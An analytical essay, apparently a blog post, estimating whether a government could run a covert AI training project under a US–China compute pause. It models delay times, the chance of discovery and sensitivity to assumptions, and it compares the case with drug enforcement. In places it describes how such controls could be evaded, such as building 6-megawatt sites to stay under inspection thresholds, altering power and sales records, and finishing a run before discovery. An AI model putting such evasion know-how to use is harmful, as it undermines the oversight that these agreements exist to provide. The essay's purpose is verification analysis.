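Alexander writes that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive military advantage. A reader of the scenario asked why it would need more than ten years to do what seems to be one year's work. Without a deal, an open race produces superintelligence in about 2031, roughly a year after the pause would have begun. The covert project also starts from the AI of 2030 but takes until about 2044.

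The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing capacity. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has. If progress were proportional to capacity, the covert project would need 200 years to match one year of that work. A delay of 14 years is consistent with progress being proportional to the square root of capacity, because the square root of 200 is about 14.

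The square-root rule is a rough reconstruction from the dates, and the group's own model is more complicated. But it shows how much the delay depends on the size of the project:

| H100-equivalents hidden | Years to do one year's open work |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 22 |
| 500,000 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 8 |
| 3 million | 6 |

The delay of more than a decade applies to the assumed 500,000. By this rule, a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need about six years. Combining the 1.5 percent with the longer delay is probably too optimistic.

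Better algorithms could shorten the delay further. The plan would require companies to publish their research, so a covert project could read it too. If published methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after five years 500,000 chips could do what 16 million could have done at the start. The AI Futures Project intends most progress to come from additional chips, which a covert project can't get, and wants regulators to slow research on algorithms. One critic doubts that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two, since they would have to judge hundreds of technical changes while companies and governments argued over each one. Another fears that researchers will find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, so counting chips would no longer offer much protection.

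Wear, however, would reduce hidden capacity over time. The same critic who doubts the regulators believes that most chips break after about five years of use, and asks how a covert project would replace them. If half the chips failed every five years, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to 125,000 in a decade. Operators could make chips last longer by running them less, but that would slow the project.

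The group reports substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions while writing. It expects to be very confident by 2040 that none exists, partly because of new technology such as reliable lie detectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will arrive under the plan's conditions. The group thinks a project of this size would very likely be discovered even without the new technology, but it is less sure.

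### Would a government try?

The critic who raised the problem of wear thinks the United States and China probably wouldn't attempt a covert project, because any government worried enough to sign such a deal would also fear what a secret project might create. The critic can't think of anyone else who could hide 100,000 chips. Another commenter replied that each government would still gain power from a somewhat better AI than its rival's, so fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit and then cheat on it.

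The second argument seems stronger for small violations. A government can believe that superintelligence would be a disaster and still want a secret model slightly above the limit, for example to break into foreign computers. It can also tell itself that the other side is doing the same. Fear of AI is more likely to deter a government from a project that aims at superintelligence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether there would be an agreement to cheat on. Its author thinks China may not believe it is losing the AI race, and that neither country would readily let its main rival threaten a growing part of its economy without agreed procedures for settling disputes. Without an agreement, governments and companies can train large models legally, and a secret project is only one of many such projects. A government that signed under pressure would probably be more tempted to withhold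 some chips. The estimate below therefore assumes that an agreement exists and doesn't account for how likely that is.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the United States and China have had an agreement for two years, and we want to know whether an undiscovered project with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents exists. Such a project could do 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The answer depends on whether anyone started a covert project, how large it is and whether anyone has discovered it.

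All the inputs are assumptions. The chance that someone started a project is 20 percent. For its size and discovery, the estimate uses three cases:

| H100-equivalents | Share of projects | Chance of discovery within two years | Share of this size and undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 100,000 | 35% | 60% | 14% |
| 500,000 | 15% | 85% | 2.25% |

The estimates of the chance of discovery are based on the few judgments available, including Koopmanschap and Barten's view that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible to hide. The critic quoted above puts the chance that espionage would reveal a covert project at more than 70 percent, but assumes that governments have also dismantled the chip industry.

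The last column adds up to about 54 percent, which is the share of projects that would remain undiscovered. With a 20 percent chance that there is a project, the chance of an undiscovered project of any size is about 11 percent. The chance of one with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.20 × (0.14 + 0.0225), or about 3 percent, and the chance of one with 500,000 is less than half a percent.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the chance of an undiscovered project with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents:

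| Input | Low value | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a project exists | 5% | 60% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Share of projects with at least 100,000 | 20% | 80% | 1.3% to 5% |
| Chance of missing a project that large | 10% | 70% | 1% to 7% |

The chance that a project exists matters most, because it has the widest plausible range. It is also the hardest factor to measure, since it depends on what a few leaders would decide under an agreement that nobody has signed. Better satellites can't narrow that range directly. If a project does exist, its size matters most to how much training it could do, because 500,000 chips can do fifty times as much as 10,000.

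The three inputs also affect each other. A government that expects inspectors to find 500,000 hidden chips may hide 100,000 instead, or abandon the project. Better detection would then reduce the number and size of projects as well as the share that escapes discovery, so the table would understate the value of better detection.

### Discovery may come too late

A training run can be over in three months, so the chance of discovery during a run is much lower than the 60 percent chance within two years. If the risk is the same every day, a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents has an 11 percent chance of discovery during a 90-day run, and one with 500,000 has a 21 percent chance. Most violators would therefore finish a single run before anyone found them, unless investigators noticed them while they were collecting chips and preparing the sites.

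A project that needs ten years is much more likely to be detected. At a constant 60 percent risk of detection every two years, it would have a 1 percent chance of staying secret throughout. The real chance is higher, since a project that has survived two years is probably better hidden than average. Even so, monitoring that is nearly useless against a government that wants one model above the limit could be adequate against a slow attempt to build superintelligence.

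How much capacity could stay hidden also depends on what counts as discovery. The AI Futures Project's range concerns what China could divert without producing unambiguous evidence. Intelligence agencies might strongly suspect a diversion long before such evidence exists, but be unable to convince their own government or unwilling to reveal a source. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest programs that encourage whistleblowers to come forward. An insider could supply proof that a photograph of a building can't, but only if they know what the chips are doing and have a safe way to report it.

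### What carries over from drugs and borders

As with drug seizures, finding fewer violations can mean that there are fewer or that inspectors are missing more. Inspections can also displace violations, as drug enforcement can. If inspectors concentrate on sites above 10 megawatts, an evader has a reason to build 6-megawatt sites, and the number of large hidden sites could fall while total hidden capacity stayed the same.

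Multipliers work much less well. If there is only one covert project, inspectors find either all of it or nothing, so a multiplier of four gives an estimate of four projects or zero. No one has a record of past covert AI projects from which to calculate a multiplier. Repeat detections won't help either, because a government whose project has been exposed will presumably close or move it.

Detection rates from other fields are unsafe to apply to covert AI projects run by governments. A cocaine trafficker has to avoid the police, customs officers and tax inspectors of every country on the route. A government employs its own police and customs officers, and can alter the electricity and sales records that foreign inspectors would ask for. A detection rate for tax evasion or smuggling by private companies would therefore probably be too high. Prices are also less informative, because a secret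 model has no street price that would fall if supply increased.

Some differences favor the inspectors. A cocaine shipment is exposed to detection for days or weeks, but a cluster is exposed for as long as it operates, because it needs power, cooling and staff. Traffickers can also replace a lost load cheaply, whereas a project that loses 100,000 of its 500,000 chips may be unable to replace them once both governments control the chip factories.

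Governments could replace some of the assumptions with measurements. A country could have one team hide 5,000 chips on its own territory and ask another to find them using only the methods available to foreign inspectors. Repeating this with different sites and numbers of chips would give actual detection rates, though a rival state would probably hide its chips better.
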